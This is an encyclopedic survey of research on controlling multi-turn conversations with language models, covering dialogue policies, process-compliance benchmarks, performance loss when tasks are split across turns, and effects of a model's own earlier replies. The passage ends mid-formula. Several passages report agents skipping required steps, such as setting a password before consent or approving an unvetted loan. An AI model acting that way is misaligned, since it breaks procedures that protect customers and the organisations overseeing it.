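# Controllability of multi-turn dialogue in large language models

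## What does it mean to control a conversation with a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most people now use one by conversing with it. The controllability of that conversation is how reliably a user, a designer or another program can make it follow a chosen course or reach a chosen outcome. Controllability is most important when the order of events matters as much as the wording. For example, a bank has to know who is writing before it discloses a balance, and a tutor may want a pupil to attempt a problem before seeing the solution. These conversations take several turns, where a turn is one message from the user or the model, and each message depends on earlier ones for its meaning.

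### How a model produces a reply

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" after "so long and thanks for". A program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If that token is "all", the probability of "the" coming next is 0.77. Repeating these steps produces a reply. The procedure does not require the purpose of a reply to be settled before its first word is generated. Some models generate working text first, which OpenAI's developer documentation page *conversation state* describes as tokens for planning a response, but this text is also generated one token at a time.

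The text that the model continues has two main parts. The first is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company building an assistant usually puts at the top. The second is the history, which contains all the earlier messages of the conversation. The model keeps no record between replies, so a program normally sends the full history with every request, as described in *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models. Some interfaces store the history on the server so that the programmer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier messages still count as input, and OpenAI bills for them again at each turn.

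This arrangement gives a designer considerable control over what the model reads. A program can insert or rewrite messages in the history, including those attributed to the model, and several recent Claude models accept new system instructions partway through a conversation. The arrangement also makes it possible to lose control by accident. For example, in one of OpenAI's methods for linking replies, top-level instructions apply only to the request that includes them, so they are lost if the program doesn't send them again with the next request.

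Each reply becomes part of the next input. If a bank's assistant wrongly writes that it has finished checking a customer's identity, that sentence stays in the history alongside true ones. The reply also changes what the customer writes next. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) express this in notation in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction research. Let *q*ₜ be the input at turn *t* and *r*ₜ the model's reply. The history before the reply is *h*ₜ = (*q*₁, *r*₁, …, *q*ₜ), and the model draws *r*ₜ from a probability distribution that depends on *h*ₜ and any extra material, such as retrieved documents. The next input, *q*ₜ₊₁, depends on both *h*ₜ and *r*ₜ. A reply can therefore be helpful in itself and still lead the conversation in the wrong direction. Tests that use a fixed transcript cannot detect this, because the user's next message is the same whatever the model wrote.

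### The vocabulary of control

Suppose a customer asks a bank's agent, a language model with access to the bank's records, for a new online banking password. The bank requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, obtain consent to the change and set the password, in that order. Real procedures are similar. Under the customer-service policy in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark for conversational agents, customers must correctly give two of their date of birth, email, phone number and address before an agent may open or change their records. A full name or a user ID is not enough.

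Researchers call the purpose of an utterance a dialogue act, or a move. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, list the acts used in a 2010 restaurant guide system, which include opening the dialogue, giving information, requesting it, confirming, denying and closing. An act usually also has content, such as the date of birth that the bank agent requests. The dialogue state is a compact record of what the conversation has established so far. It covers every turn, so if a customer gave a phone number early on and a date of birth three messages later, the state includes both. A dialogue policy is a rule or a trained model that maps the state to the next act.

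| Dialogue state | Act under the bank's policy | One possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Identity not verified | Request two personal details | "What are your date of birth and phone number?" |
| Identity verified, no consent yet | Ask for confirmation | "Shall I replace your current password now?" |
| Identity verified, consent given | Set the password and report it | "Your new password is active." |
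| Password set | Close | "Thank you for getting in touch." |

Policies can be subtler than this table. A spoken dialogue system may compare its confidence in what it recognized with three thresholds, and then reject the utterance, ask the user whether its interpretation is right, repeat that interpretation in passing, or continue.

A controller is a component outside the language model that decides, wholly or partly, what the model does next. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for customer support. After each operation on the company's systems, the controller reads the result, selects the next task, and replaces the model's prompt and the set of operations the model can use. A controller may also withhold a single action from the model. In the *CXBench* tests (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model normally drafts a change to a customer's account, and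 a separate program submits the draft once the customer has confirmed the details.

A controller may try to determine the course of the conversation, the content of each reply or its style. The course is the sequence of acts and topics. Content covers what a reply asserts, for instance whether it names the right fee and whether it is faithful to its source. Style covers tone, role and difficulty. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists the request for one tone, role or style throughout as a separate pattern of instruction from constraints that the user adds along the way. Success with one of the three implies little about the others. For example, the bank agent can be courteous and accurate throughout and still set the password before it has consent.

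The content of a dialogue can limit how simple its style can become. *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features* (2025) describes models whose language level a designer can adjust, with a separate score for the quality of the dialogue. In dialogues modelled on textbooks, the model has to do particular things, and these may need long sentences or complex structures.

Controllability also has a narrower, mathematical sense. *GenCtrl* (2026) treats a dialogue as a discrete-time control system whose inputs are the user's prompts. The everyday sense also covers controllers that edit the history or withhold an operation.

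### Being able to do a thing and doing it when required

A model can have every skill the bank's procedure requires and still not follow it. It may be able to ask for a date of birth, request consent and operate the password system correctly, but use the password system before doing the other two. Capability is what a model can do, and controllability is whether it does it when and how someone else has specified. Balaji and colleagues describe a loan agent that skips the risk assessment and goes straight to approval, so the applicant gets a loan that nobody vetted.

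Yu and colleagues measured this gap in 120 customer-service tasks from six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. In one task, a customer disputes an unauthorized payment. If the bank wants written confirmation of an oral complaint, a US regulation requires it to tell the customer and give the address to send it to. An agent that files the dispute but omits this notice leaves the same record as one that complies. Seven models attempted every task, with another language model playing the customer. They reached the right outcome in 69.3% of 840 runs, but both reached it and met the process requirements in only 13.8%. In banking, the two rates were 94.3% (132 of 140 runs) and 5.7% (8 of 140).

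The low figures rest on a strict standard and largely on an automated judge. A run fails if it misses a single requirement, and of the 466 runs with a right outcome and a faulty process, 329 failed only on a language model's judgment. Checks based on fixed rules, such as rules about the order of events, found violations in the other 137, which is still nearly a quarter of all the runs that reached the right outcome. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with the judge in 88% of cases, but Yu and colleagues had used those same runs to refine the judge. They also scored whole conversations rather than each skill separately, so some failures may be failures of capability after all, as when a model cannot tell that a rule applies. The seven models tested were not the newest as of October 2026, and the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is newer than any of the OpenAI models among them.

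Stronger models often follow a procedure better. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on tasks where certain checks must precede an action, and counted a run as a pass only if the agent had made the checks. On the healthcare tasks, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, passed 91.5%, GPT-4o passed 73.9% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini passed 26.2%. But a model that often reaches the right outcome may still rarely follow the procedure. In the tests of Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but when the process also had to be right, their rates were 13.3% and 21.7%. With 120 runs per model, the margins of error for these two lower rates overlap, so the difference between them is at most suggestive, but both are far below 77.5%.

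### From separate modules to a single model

Designers firmly controlled conversations with early dialogue systems. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, matched patterns in the user's sentence and returned a prepared transformation. GUS, a travel-planning system from 1977, introduced the frame, a form with slots such as the departure city and the date. The simplest policy for a frame is to ask questions until every slot is full, query a database and report the answer. According to Jurafsky and Martin, this design dominated industry for more than thirty years. With telephone menus, too, the company knows in advance every path a call can take, but the caller has to fit one of them.

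Later research split the work into modules. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (Ni, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard chain of four modules, which interpret the user's message, update the dialogue state, choose the next act and put that act into words. The second and third together form the dialogue manager, the system's central controller. From about 2000, researchers trained the choice of act by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful dialogues, and some systems kept a set of probabilities over possible states because speech recognition is unreliable. The system still chose the act before the wording. Once it had decided to recommend a French restaurant called Au Midi in Midtown, the last module could change how the recommendation was phrased but not whether it was made. A designer could read the state after any turn, find the module at fault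 and correct it. However, errors in an early module spread to the later ones, and fixed templates made the dialogue stiff and narrow.

End-to-end systems replaced the chain with one network that maps the history directly to a reply, and large language models made that approach general. They cope with digressions, unusual phrasing and topics that no designer foresaw. A language model must still work out, in some form, where the conversation stands and what should come next, but *Latent-IM* (Avsian, Dokme et al., 2026) observes that it does so within its hidden activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to each token. This leaves designers without a table of states to inspect or a policy to edit, which is where they used to intervene. Most later attempts at control restore some part of the old dialogue manager, either around the model as a hand-written flow or inside it through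 training.

### Choosing a move and carrying it out

To control a turn, something has to choose the right move, and the model has to carry it out. Suppose the bank's customer has proved their identity and the right next move is to ask for consent. If the next message announces a new password, the choice was wrong. If a controller chose to ask for consent but the model wrote a friendly paragraph about password safety without asking, the choice was right and the execution failed. Both the choice and the execution have to succeed at every step. If each succeeded 95% of the time, independently, a three-step procedure would come out right about 74% of the time.

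Avsian and colleagues measured the links separately, using three models that accept speech and recordings of people working on a shared task. In the main set of recordings, one person describes a route and another, whose map differs slightly, tries to draw it. The system has to supply the second person's next message, which may acknowledge, check, explain, query or reply. For the first link, a small network using the language model's activations predicted the human's move correctly 60% of the time. Always guessing the most common move scores 42%, and GPT-4o also scored 42% when prompted to name the move.

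Part of the shortfall comes from using human choices as the measure, because people in the same position do different things. The words "do you see what I mean" drew a "yeah" from one listener and a question from another. Where human choices varied most, the researchers estimated the best attainable score at 49%, and their network reached 46%. The human move is also not always the best one. One listener answered "Uh-huh" to an instruction about Roman baths that were missing from their map, and the mismatch became clear only after the next instruction. A bank's procedure is easier to measure against because it specifies the right move.

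For the second link, the researchers supplied the correct move and counted how often the reply performed it. The best existing method, which generates several candidate replies and picks one, succeeded 49.6% of the time. Their own method, which adds a learned direction to the model's activations while it generates, succeeded 60.0% of the time. They also report 34.4% for plain prompting, but their results give identical figures for models that received no move, so 34.4% is probably the success rate without guidance. Another language model classified the replies and matched the majority of human annotators on 73.9% of a sample, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages.

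When the full system had to predict the move as well as steer the model towards it, it matched the human's move 46.9% of the time. Using a language model to predict the move, and passing that prediction on in the prompt, reached only 27.6%, which was worse than leaving the model alone. Extra information about the previous speaker's move raised the network's precision in predicting replies from 53% to 64%, but this did not improve the conversation, because steering towards a reply produced one only 14% of the time, compared with 99% for a query. Avsian and colleagues got better results by switching the steering off whenever the network predicted a reply and leaving the wording to the unaided model.

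## How much worse do models do when a task is spread over several turns?

Users seldom give a language model the whole task in their first message, so the model has to combine details from several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks both as one complete instruction and in pieces over several turns. On average, the models lost 39% of their score when the task came in pieces.

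### The same task, whole or in pieces

The researchers took about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into at least three pieces, called shards. The first shard states the general aim, and each later shard adds one detail. In one example, a school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the pupil must work out how long Jay needs to have 60. In the sharded version, the first message asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The next four mention the sister he will fight, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and, finally, the melting.

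After the fourth message, the natural answer is 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. The fifth message adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, or 8 an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours. A model that has already answered 3 hours must recalculate. If it keeps the 3 hours and adds the time needed to replace the 24 snowballs that melt meanwhile, it gets 4.2 hours.

Laban and colleagues compared three conditions. In the full condition, the model receives the original instruction in one message. In the concatenated condition, it receives all the pieces of that instruction as a list in one message. In the sharded condition, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has access to all the pieces, picks the one that best fits the conversation so far, rewords it and reveals at most one per turn. The model being tested isn't told that the task will arrive in pieces. Whenever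 it offers an answer, a program scores it, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. The best answer at any turn counts, so a model can have several chances in the sharded condition but only one in the others.

In the concatenated condition, where models received all the pieces of a split instruction together as a list, they kept 95.1% of their score on the original instructions on average. This figure is high partly because the researchers had discarded instructions whose joined pieces scored less than 80% of the original. Even so, the rewording cannot explain a drop of 39%, because any information lost in splitting the instructions would have lowered scores in this condition too.

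The six tasks were writing a Python function, writing a database query, writing commands for other programs ("actions"), solving a maths problem, captioning a table, and summarizing about 20 documents with citations. Answers to the first four were marked right or wrong, and answers to the last two were scored from 0 to 100. The models ranged from small ones such as Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest of early 2025. Two of them, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, which generate working text before they reply. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

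### Good runs get a little worse and bad runs much worse

The repeated runs allowed the researchers to separate what a model can do from how dependably it does it. Let *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ be the scores, from 0 to 100, of *n* runs of one instruction. The three measures are:

- average performance, *P* = (*S*₁ + … + *S*ₙ) / *n*
- aptitude, *A* = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability, *U* = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

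Aptitude measures how well a model does in a good run, and unreliability measures how far a bad run falls below a good one. The researchers calculated both for each instruction and then averaged them over all the instructions.

Two models with the same average score can differ widely in aptitude and unreliability. Suppose each averages 60 over ten pass-or-fail instructions. The first solves six instructions in every run and never solves the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. The first model lacks the skill to solve four of the instructions, whereas the second has a control problem because it can solve nine but does not do so dependably.

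The models in the experiment moved towards the second pattern. The table gives averages over all 15, first in points on the 0 to 100 scale and then as relative changes. (A fall from 80 to 60 is a fall of 20 points, or 25%.)

| Measure | Whole instruction | In pieces | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 66.5 | 39.6 | −26.9 | −39% |
| Aptitude | 76.2 | 64.5 | −11.7 | −16% |
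| Unreliability | 23.5 | 49.9 | +26.4 | +112% |

The relative changes come from Laban and colleagues. They differ slightly from those calculated from the columns, probably because of rounding and the order of averaging. The researchers also report a drop from 90% to 65%, but their results for the six tasks do not average to those figures.

When instructions came in pieces instead of whole, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 83 to 71 in its good runs (90th percentile) and from 70 to 20 in its bad runs (10th percentile). Stronger models were more reliable with whole instructions, but this advantage nearly disappeared with pieces, and every model had an unreliability between 44 and 63. Each model lost between a third and a half of its score. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, losing 36% and 39%.

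Aptitude fell only a little partly because of how it is defined. When a pass-or-fail task is run ten times, a few successes are enough for full aptitude, and a mixture of successes and failures usually gives an unreliability of 100. So the result mostly means that models solved only some of the time tasks that they had solved nearly every time before. For a user who has just one conversation, that can be as bad as a missing skill, but a second attempt may well succeed.

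Spreading a task over several turns doesn't hurt performance if each turn can be handled on its own. Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate ten German sentences into English, two per message, and neither model did worse than when it received the whole text at once. In the snowball problem, by contrast, a late detail changes the entire answer. The researchers expect large drops in performance when the model has to produce something new, the task has at least three separate requirements, and each requirement affects the whole solution.

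### Four behaviours that accompany failure

From their analysis of the conversations, Laban and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to four behaviours, the first of which is answering too early. In the code and maths tasks, conversations in which the model made its first attempt during the first fifth of the exchange scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and its guesses may conflict with what the user adds later.

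The second behaviour is that models build on their earlier attempts instead of replacing them. Answers grew longer with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to an instruction given all at once. Even correct answers were longer, with correct programs averaging 850 characters when the instruction was split across turns and 668 when it came in a single message.

Models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. This shows in the summary task, where each message supplies new documents that the summary has to cite. In summaries written after the eighth message, 20% of citations were to documents from that message and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to documents from the second and third.

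The fourth behaviour is writing at length. When the researchers sorted the runs of each instruction by the length of the model's replies, the shortest fifth scored higher than the longest fifth on five of the six tasks, for example 55.3 against 42.5 in code. On the sixth task, writing commands for other programs, the longest fifth scored higher, with 50.8 against 41.5. Longer replies probably contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with the user's requirements.

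All four findings are correlations. The researchers did not control when a model answered or how much it wrote, so a confusing first message, for example, could have caused both the early answer and the failure. Later studies offer competing explanations of what goes wrong.

### Repetition, hints and less randomness

If models lose track of details, repeating the details should help. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating them on the four pass-or-fail tasks. Recap adds one last message that restates everything the user has said. In Snowball, the user repeats all earlier details at every turn and adds the new one.

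| Average performance | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The same, with Recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| The same, with Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Snowball recovered 6.2 of the 33.9 points GPT-4o had lost (18%) and 11.4 of the 36.4 points GPT-4o-mini had lost (31%). Laban and colleagues put the recovery at 15 to 20%, which fits only GPT-4o. Recap recovered more, 52% for GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-4o-mini, but using it requires knowing which message is the last.

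Recap's final message contains much the same list as the concatenated condition, yet GPT-4o scored 76.6 with Recap and 90.9 with the list alone. The main difference is the conversation before the list, which suggests that the earlier turns lowered the score even though the final message contained all the details.

Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt that the user might not provide everything at once, and that it could ask for clarification, raised its average only from 59.1 to 60.2. Its score rose 7 points in code but fell 6 in commands for other programs.

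Reducing randomness also had limited success. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses the next token, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. When GPT-4o received the whole instruction at once, lowering its temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. When the instruction was split across turns, its unreliability was still 29.7 with both the model and the simulated user at zero, and GPT-4o-mini's was 30.5. Even at temperature zero, rounding differences in the hardware can change a token. The effect is limited in a single reply, but a change early in a conversation can alter every later message.

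The most effective remedy, which Laban and colleagues recommend, is for users to ask the model to gather everything they have said into one instruction, and then to start a new conversation with that instruction. This imitates the concatenated condition, where models did nearly as well as with the original instruction. But it is extra work for users, and a company that builds an assistant cannot count on its customers to do it.

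### When the user considers a change

The users in these experiments only add details, but real users also suggest changes and then drop them. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with a benchmark called Intent-Eval, which adapts 414 of the sharded tasks on code, databases, actions and maths. The eight models in the main comparison include Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as well as small, older ones such as Llama-3.1-8B.

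In one task, a chef buys 4 bags of onions. Each bag weighs 50 pounds and onions cost $1.50 a pound, so the bill is $300. After mentioning the 4 bags, the user does one of four things: goes straight on to the remaining details, asks two neutral questions (such as why the number of bags matters), proposes 2 bags and accepts the change, or proposes 2 bags and rejects it. The correct answer changes only if the user accepts, in which case it is $150. The researchers also put the task into a single message, with and without the proposal. They scored only the final reply, which is stricter than counting the best answer at any turn.

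| What the user does | All in one message | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| States the task | 91.73% | 55.43% |
| Also asks two neutral questions | not tested | 51.00% |
| Also proposes a change and accepts it | 85.11% | 49.88% |
| Also proposes a change and rejects it | 84.21% | 47.37% |

Accuracy fell by 36.30 points, a relative drop of about 40%, when the task was spread over several turns. It fell by another 4.43 points when two neutral questions were added, although they didn't change the task. Accuracy was 8.06 points lower with a rejected change than in the plain conversation, and 5.55 points lower with an accepted one. But both add two user messages, as the neutral questions do, so the conversation with neutral questions is the fairer comparison. Compared with that conversation, accuracy was 3.63 points lower with a rejected change and 1.12 points lower with an accepted one.

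Models lose accuracy even when a proposed change and the decision to accept or reject it appear in a single message. They scored 90.85% when the change was written directly into the task, so the revised tasks were hardly more difficult than the originals. Accuracy was 5.74 points lower when one message stated the old value, proposed a new one and accepted it. When the proposal was rejected, accuracy was 7.52 points lower than on the original task.

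Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat whatever a conversation mentions as being in effect. In one of their examples, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks, so Jairus earns $6 more. The user proposed raising Jairus's rate to $0.90 and then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6-Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake when it kept a car payment at 20% of a paycheck after the user had changed it to 21%.

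To see how common such mistakes are, the researchers collected new errors from ten models, meaning cases where a model answered correctly in the plain conversation but incorrectly after a proposal. The rejected content appeared in 446 of 748 new errors after a rejection (59.6%), and the replaced content appeared in 201 of 649 after an acceptance (31.0%). The automatic check also searched explanations and code comments, so some of these replies may mention the old value without using it. The explanation therefore fits many of the errors after a rejection but does not account for most of those after an acceptance.

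Models lose more accuracy when a user repeatedly changes their mind than when the user asks neutral questions. The accuracy of four models fell by an average of 20.77 points when the user proposed and rejected four different changes to the same detail, and by 8.13 points after four rounds of neutral questions.

### Progress in code and odd results elsewhere

Results vary widely by task around the average of 55.43%. Accuracy fell least in code, from 86.9% in one message to 74.8% over several turns. It fell from 93.6% to 64.1% in maths, from 94.8% to 45.6% in actions, and from 91.5% to 38.7% in databases.

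Some models now lose little on coding tasks spread over several turns. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 96% with a single message and at least 85% in all four kinds of conversation, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 98% and at least 86%. In the 2025 experiment, the best model reached only 72.6% in code over several turns, even though its best attempt counted. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers' recent work on coding assistants may explain the improvement.

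This robustness is uneven, though. In code, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88% both when the task simply arrived in pieces and after an accepted change, but 58% after two neutral questions. The proposed changes in code were also easy, since they affected only the name of a function or method, not what the program had to do.

Five of the eight models had oddly similar results on the database tasks. Over several turns, each solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks (about 42% or 43%), though all five scored above 92% with a single message. This similarity suggests a shared obstacle, possibly in the test itself, and Chen and colleagues do not explain it. Higher scores are possible, since GPT-5.6-Luna reached 48.6% after accepted changes, and Gemma 4 rose from 42.06% to 64.49% after the researchers trained it on conversations of this kind.

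The results on actions tasks raise a similar doubt, because part of the 36-point drop may reflect the form of the last message rather than a loss of information. A complete answer is often a set of commands, and only the final reply counts, so a model that ended with just the newest command would fail even if it had kept track of all the others. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model on the other three kinds of task, had the highest multi-turn score of the eight models, 55.77%. The same training raised Gemma 4's score from 40.38% to 82.69%.

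### Conversations of up to 76 turns

Most of the conversations in these two experiments are short, since a typical instruction in the 2025 set had three to five pieces. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer ones, with 209 tasks in Chinese that run for 12 to 76 turns. Many of the turns are irrelevant to the final question. In one task, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for ten flowers that are easy to grow. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so a reply that recommends them fails.

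The tasks test six skills: remembering a passing remark, following many accumulated rules, using the latest value of a figure, picking out objects by several attributes, waiting to act until the conditions are met, and working out what a word like "it" refers to. Ye and colleagues tested 22 configurations of leading models, including some models both with and without reasoning. The best, GPT-5.5, earned 77.2% of the available credit but met every requirement in only 41.1% of its replies.

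The 41% accuracy does not show how much long conversations hurt performance, because the researchers chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, and their main results include no version with everything in one message. The benchmark is more informative about which skills are weak. Even the best configuration earned only 64.8% of the credit on holding back from an action. In one of these tasks, a company must confirm a set of formal conditions before it quarantines a batch of medicine. The user supplies only weaker signs of trouble and asks for the quarantine plan, and the model should list what is still missing instead of writing the plan.

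Reasoning helped here, unlike in the 2025 experiment. Ye and colleagues ran five models with and without reasoning, and each scored 7 to 14 points higher with it, though the gains were smallest on holding back. This is the better test of reasoning because it compares each model with itself, while Laban and colleagues compared o3 and DeepSeek-R1 with other models. But the tasks also differ, and a model that reasons well over a long record may still answer too early when a user has left something out.

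By autumn 2026, the best models were stronger than any that Chen and colleagues or Ye and colleagues tested, so their figures may overstate the problem for those models.

### Do simulated users make the task too hard?

A common worry about these experiments is that no real person talks like the simulated user. People often give several details at once, and they may start with the ones they consider important. Laban and colleagues concede that revealing one minimal piece per turn can seem unrealistic and even adversarial, but they reply that the simulated user always provides every detail in the end, never misunderstands the model and never gives up in frustration. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, they add that scoring the best attempt also favours the sharded condition. They conclude that the experiment probably underestimates the problem.

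Laban and colleagues also tested whether the size of the pieces matters. They took 31 instructions with eight pieces each and merged the pieces into seven, six and so on down to one, so the task stayed the same and only the number of messages changed. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's went from 32 to 45 and then 56. Two turns were enough to cause a large part of the increase, so the extreme splitting cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4o's rise from 49 to 71 contradicts the researchers' stronger claim that the size of the pieces makes no major difference to reliability. These instructions were also more complex than most, so splitting a simpler task in two might increase unreliability less.

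The test does not address how the simulated user responds. Real users often object to a wrong answer, but the simulated user rarely did and usually just supplied the next detail. Real users can also answer three questions in one message, while the simulated user is allowed to reveal only one detail per turn, so a model that sensibly asks for everything it needs gains little by asking. These features make the test harder than some real conversations, and it is not clear that its gentler features outweigh them. Manual checks found that simulation errors disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of conversations, but this shows only that the simulator followed its rules.

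Some evidence comes from real use. Laban and colleagues cite a study in which people who had to pass on a complete task through a chat window conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. Ye and colleagues examined 1,875 conversations from a large Chinese chatbot, drawn from a pool that a filter had marked as probably faulty. They found a substantial error by the model in 1,354, and 643 of those errors matched one of their six skills. Because the filter selected for failure, these numbers show that real users encounter such errors too, but not how often.

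## Are models misled by their own earlier replies or by what users leave unsaid?

When a user spreads the details of a task over several messages, the model's own replies accumulate between them. Researchers disagree about why models do worse in this setting. Some blame the replies, because the model may rely on an earlier wrong guess or copy the form of what it wrote before. Others blame gaps in what the user says, which lead the model to work on a task the user did not have in mind. Researchers can test these explanations by editing the history and checking whether the model does better.

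### Replacing the model's replies with "Acknowledged"

Li, Li and colleagues (*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, 2026) ran the sharded tasks from the 2025 experiment on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". The model wrote a new final reply, and only that reply counted.

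Removing the models' own text raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Splitting the tasks had lowered the five models' scores by about 0.186 on average, so the removal recovered roughly a seventh of the loss.

This small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on actions but fell by 0.133 on code. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149 across all tasks, while the other four models gained. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Li and colleagues compared each replay with the original result, not with a rerun of the unedited conversation, so some of these results might have changed even without the edit.

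The gain on actions may occur because a model that has already written most of the required commands may include only the newest ones in its final answer. When the earlier commands are removed from its context, it has to write the whole set. In code, an earlier draft is probably more often worth building on.

The edit also shortens the history, which could raise scores by itself. To check this, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until the filler was as long as the original replies. In the 264 conversations they compared, scores rose by 0.068 with the long filler and 0.069 with the single word, so the content of the earlier replies matters, not just their length. But after answering "Acknowledged" five times, the model may be more likely to do so a sixth time, in which case the experiment understates the harm done by the original replies.

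Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations in which the model had scored worse than with the whole instruction, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model rewrite all the later ones. At least one replacement improved the result in 151 of these conversations (63.7%). On average, though, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation did not change the result and 10.8% made it worse. The 63.7% probably overestimates how often a single reply causes the lower score, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and most had started from a failure. When the researchers ran 60 of the most influential replacements twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

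### Does the same happen in real chats?

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the users' later messages given different versions of the conversation history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the same model's answer given the full history.

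| What the model could read | Models whose answers were about as good as with the full history |
|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 |
| Only the user's messages | 1 of 4 |
| Only the current message | 0 of 4 |

Shorter histories are often enough, partly because real users change the subject. Of the later messages, 36.4% were new requests that needed no history. In a sharded task, by contrast, every piece matters. But another 33.1% of the later messages referred to something earlier without giving specifics, such as "The second one is not working", which can't be understood without the reply it refers to.

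These comparisons do not fully answer the question in the paper's title, because the replies in the history came from the original chats, not from the models being tested. When Huang and colleagues gave each model its own earlier replies, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better without them, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with them. The effect also varied by model in the experiment with "Acknowledged".

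The researchers also looked for "context pollution", meaning errors or habits that spread from one reply to later ones. In one chat, Qwen3-4B wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators, then repeated the mistake in an abstract. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%). Most often, the model had carried on with an earlier task or story after the user asked for something else.

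Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the pollution disappeared from all 96 of the flagged replies they retested. This result was almost guaranteed because the history no longer contained an error to repeat, and it does not show that the new replies were better. Their test on 103 sharded maths problems is more informative because those problems have right answers. Accuracy on them partly recovered when they removed the model's earlier replies.

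### Conversational inertia

A model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that models treat their own earlier replies as such examples and copy them, even when those replies were poor. The paper calls this conversational inertia.

Their first evidence comes from attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The researchers averaged these weights over all the attention heads in a model's last layer. They found that the tenth token of a new reply, for example, gave unusual weight to tokens near the tenth position of earlier replies. This pattern appears as diagonal stripes on a plot. They measure inertia by adding up the attention within five tokens of the matching position. As the history grew, attention to earlier replies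 rose steadily, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

A maze experiment shows the effect on behaviour. The model always started from the same place with the same goal, but its history contained either four useful moves or a pointless loop of right, left, right, left. After the loop, a model that could read only the last six rounds scored 3.1. The original loop soon dropped out of its history, but by then the model had usually repeated it. Under a rule Wan and colleagues call Clip Context, which let the history grow to 12 rounds and then cut it back to the latest round, the model scored 32.8.

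They also trained models to resist inertia. At each step, the model proposed one action after reading a long history, *a*ₗ, and another after reading only the recent rounds, *a*ₛ. Training then made the second more likely than the first by minimizing, for each pair,

*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*a*ₛ | *c*) / π₀(*a*ₛ | *c*)] − β log [π(*a*ₗ | *c*) / π₀(*a*ₗ | *c*)] )

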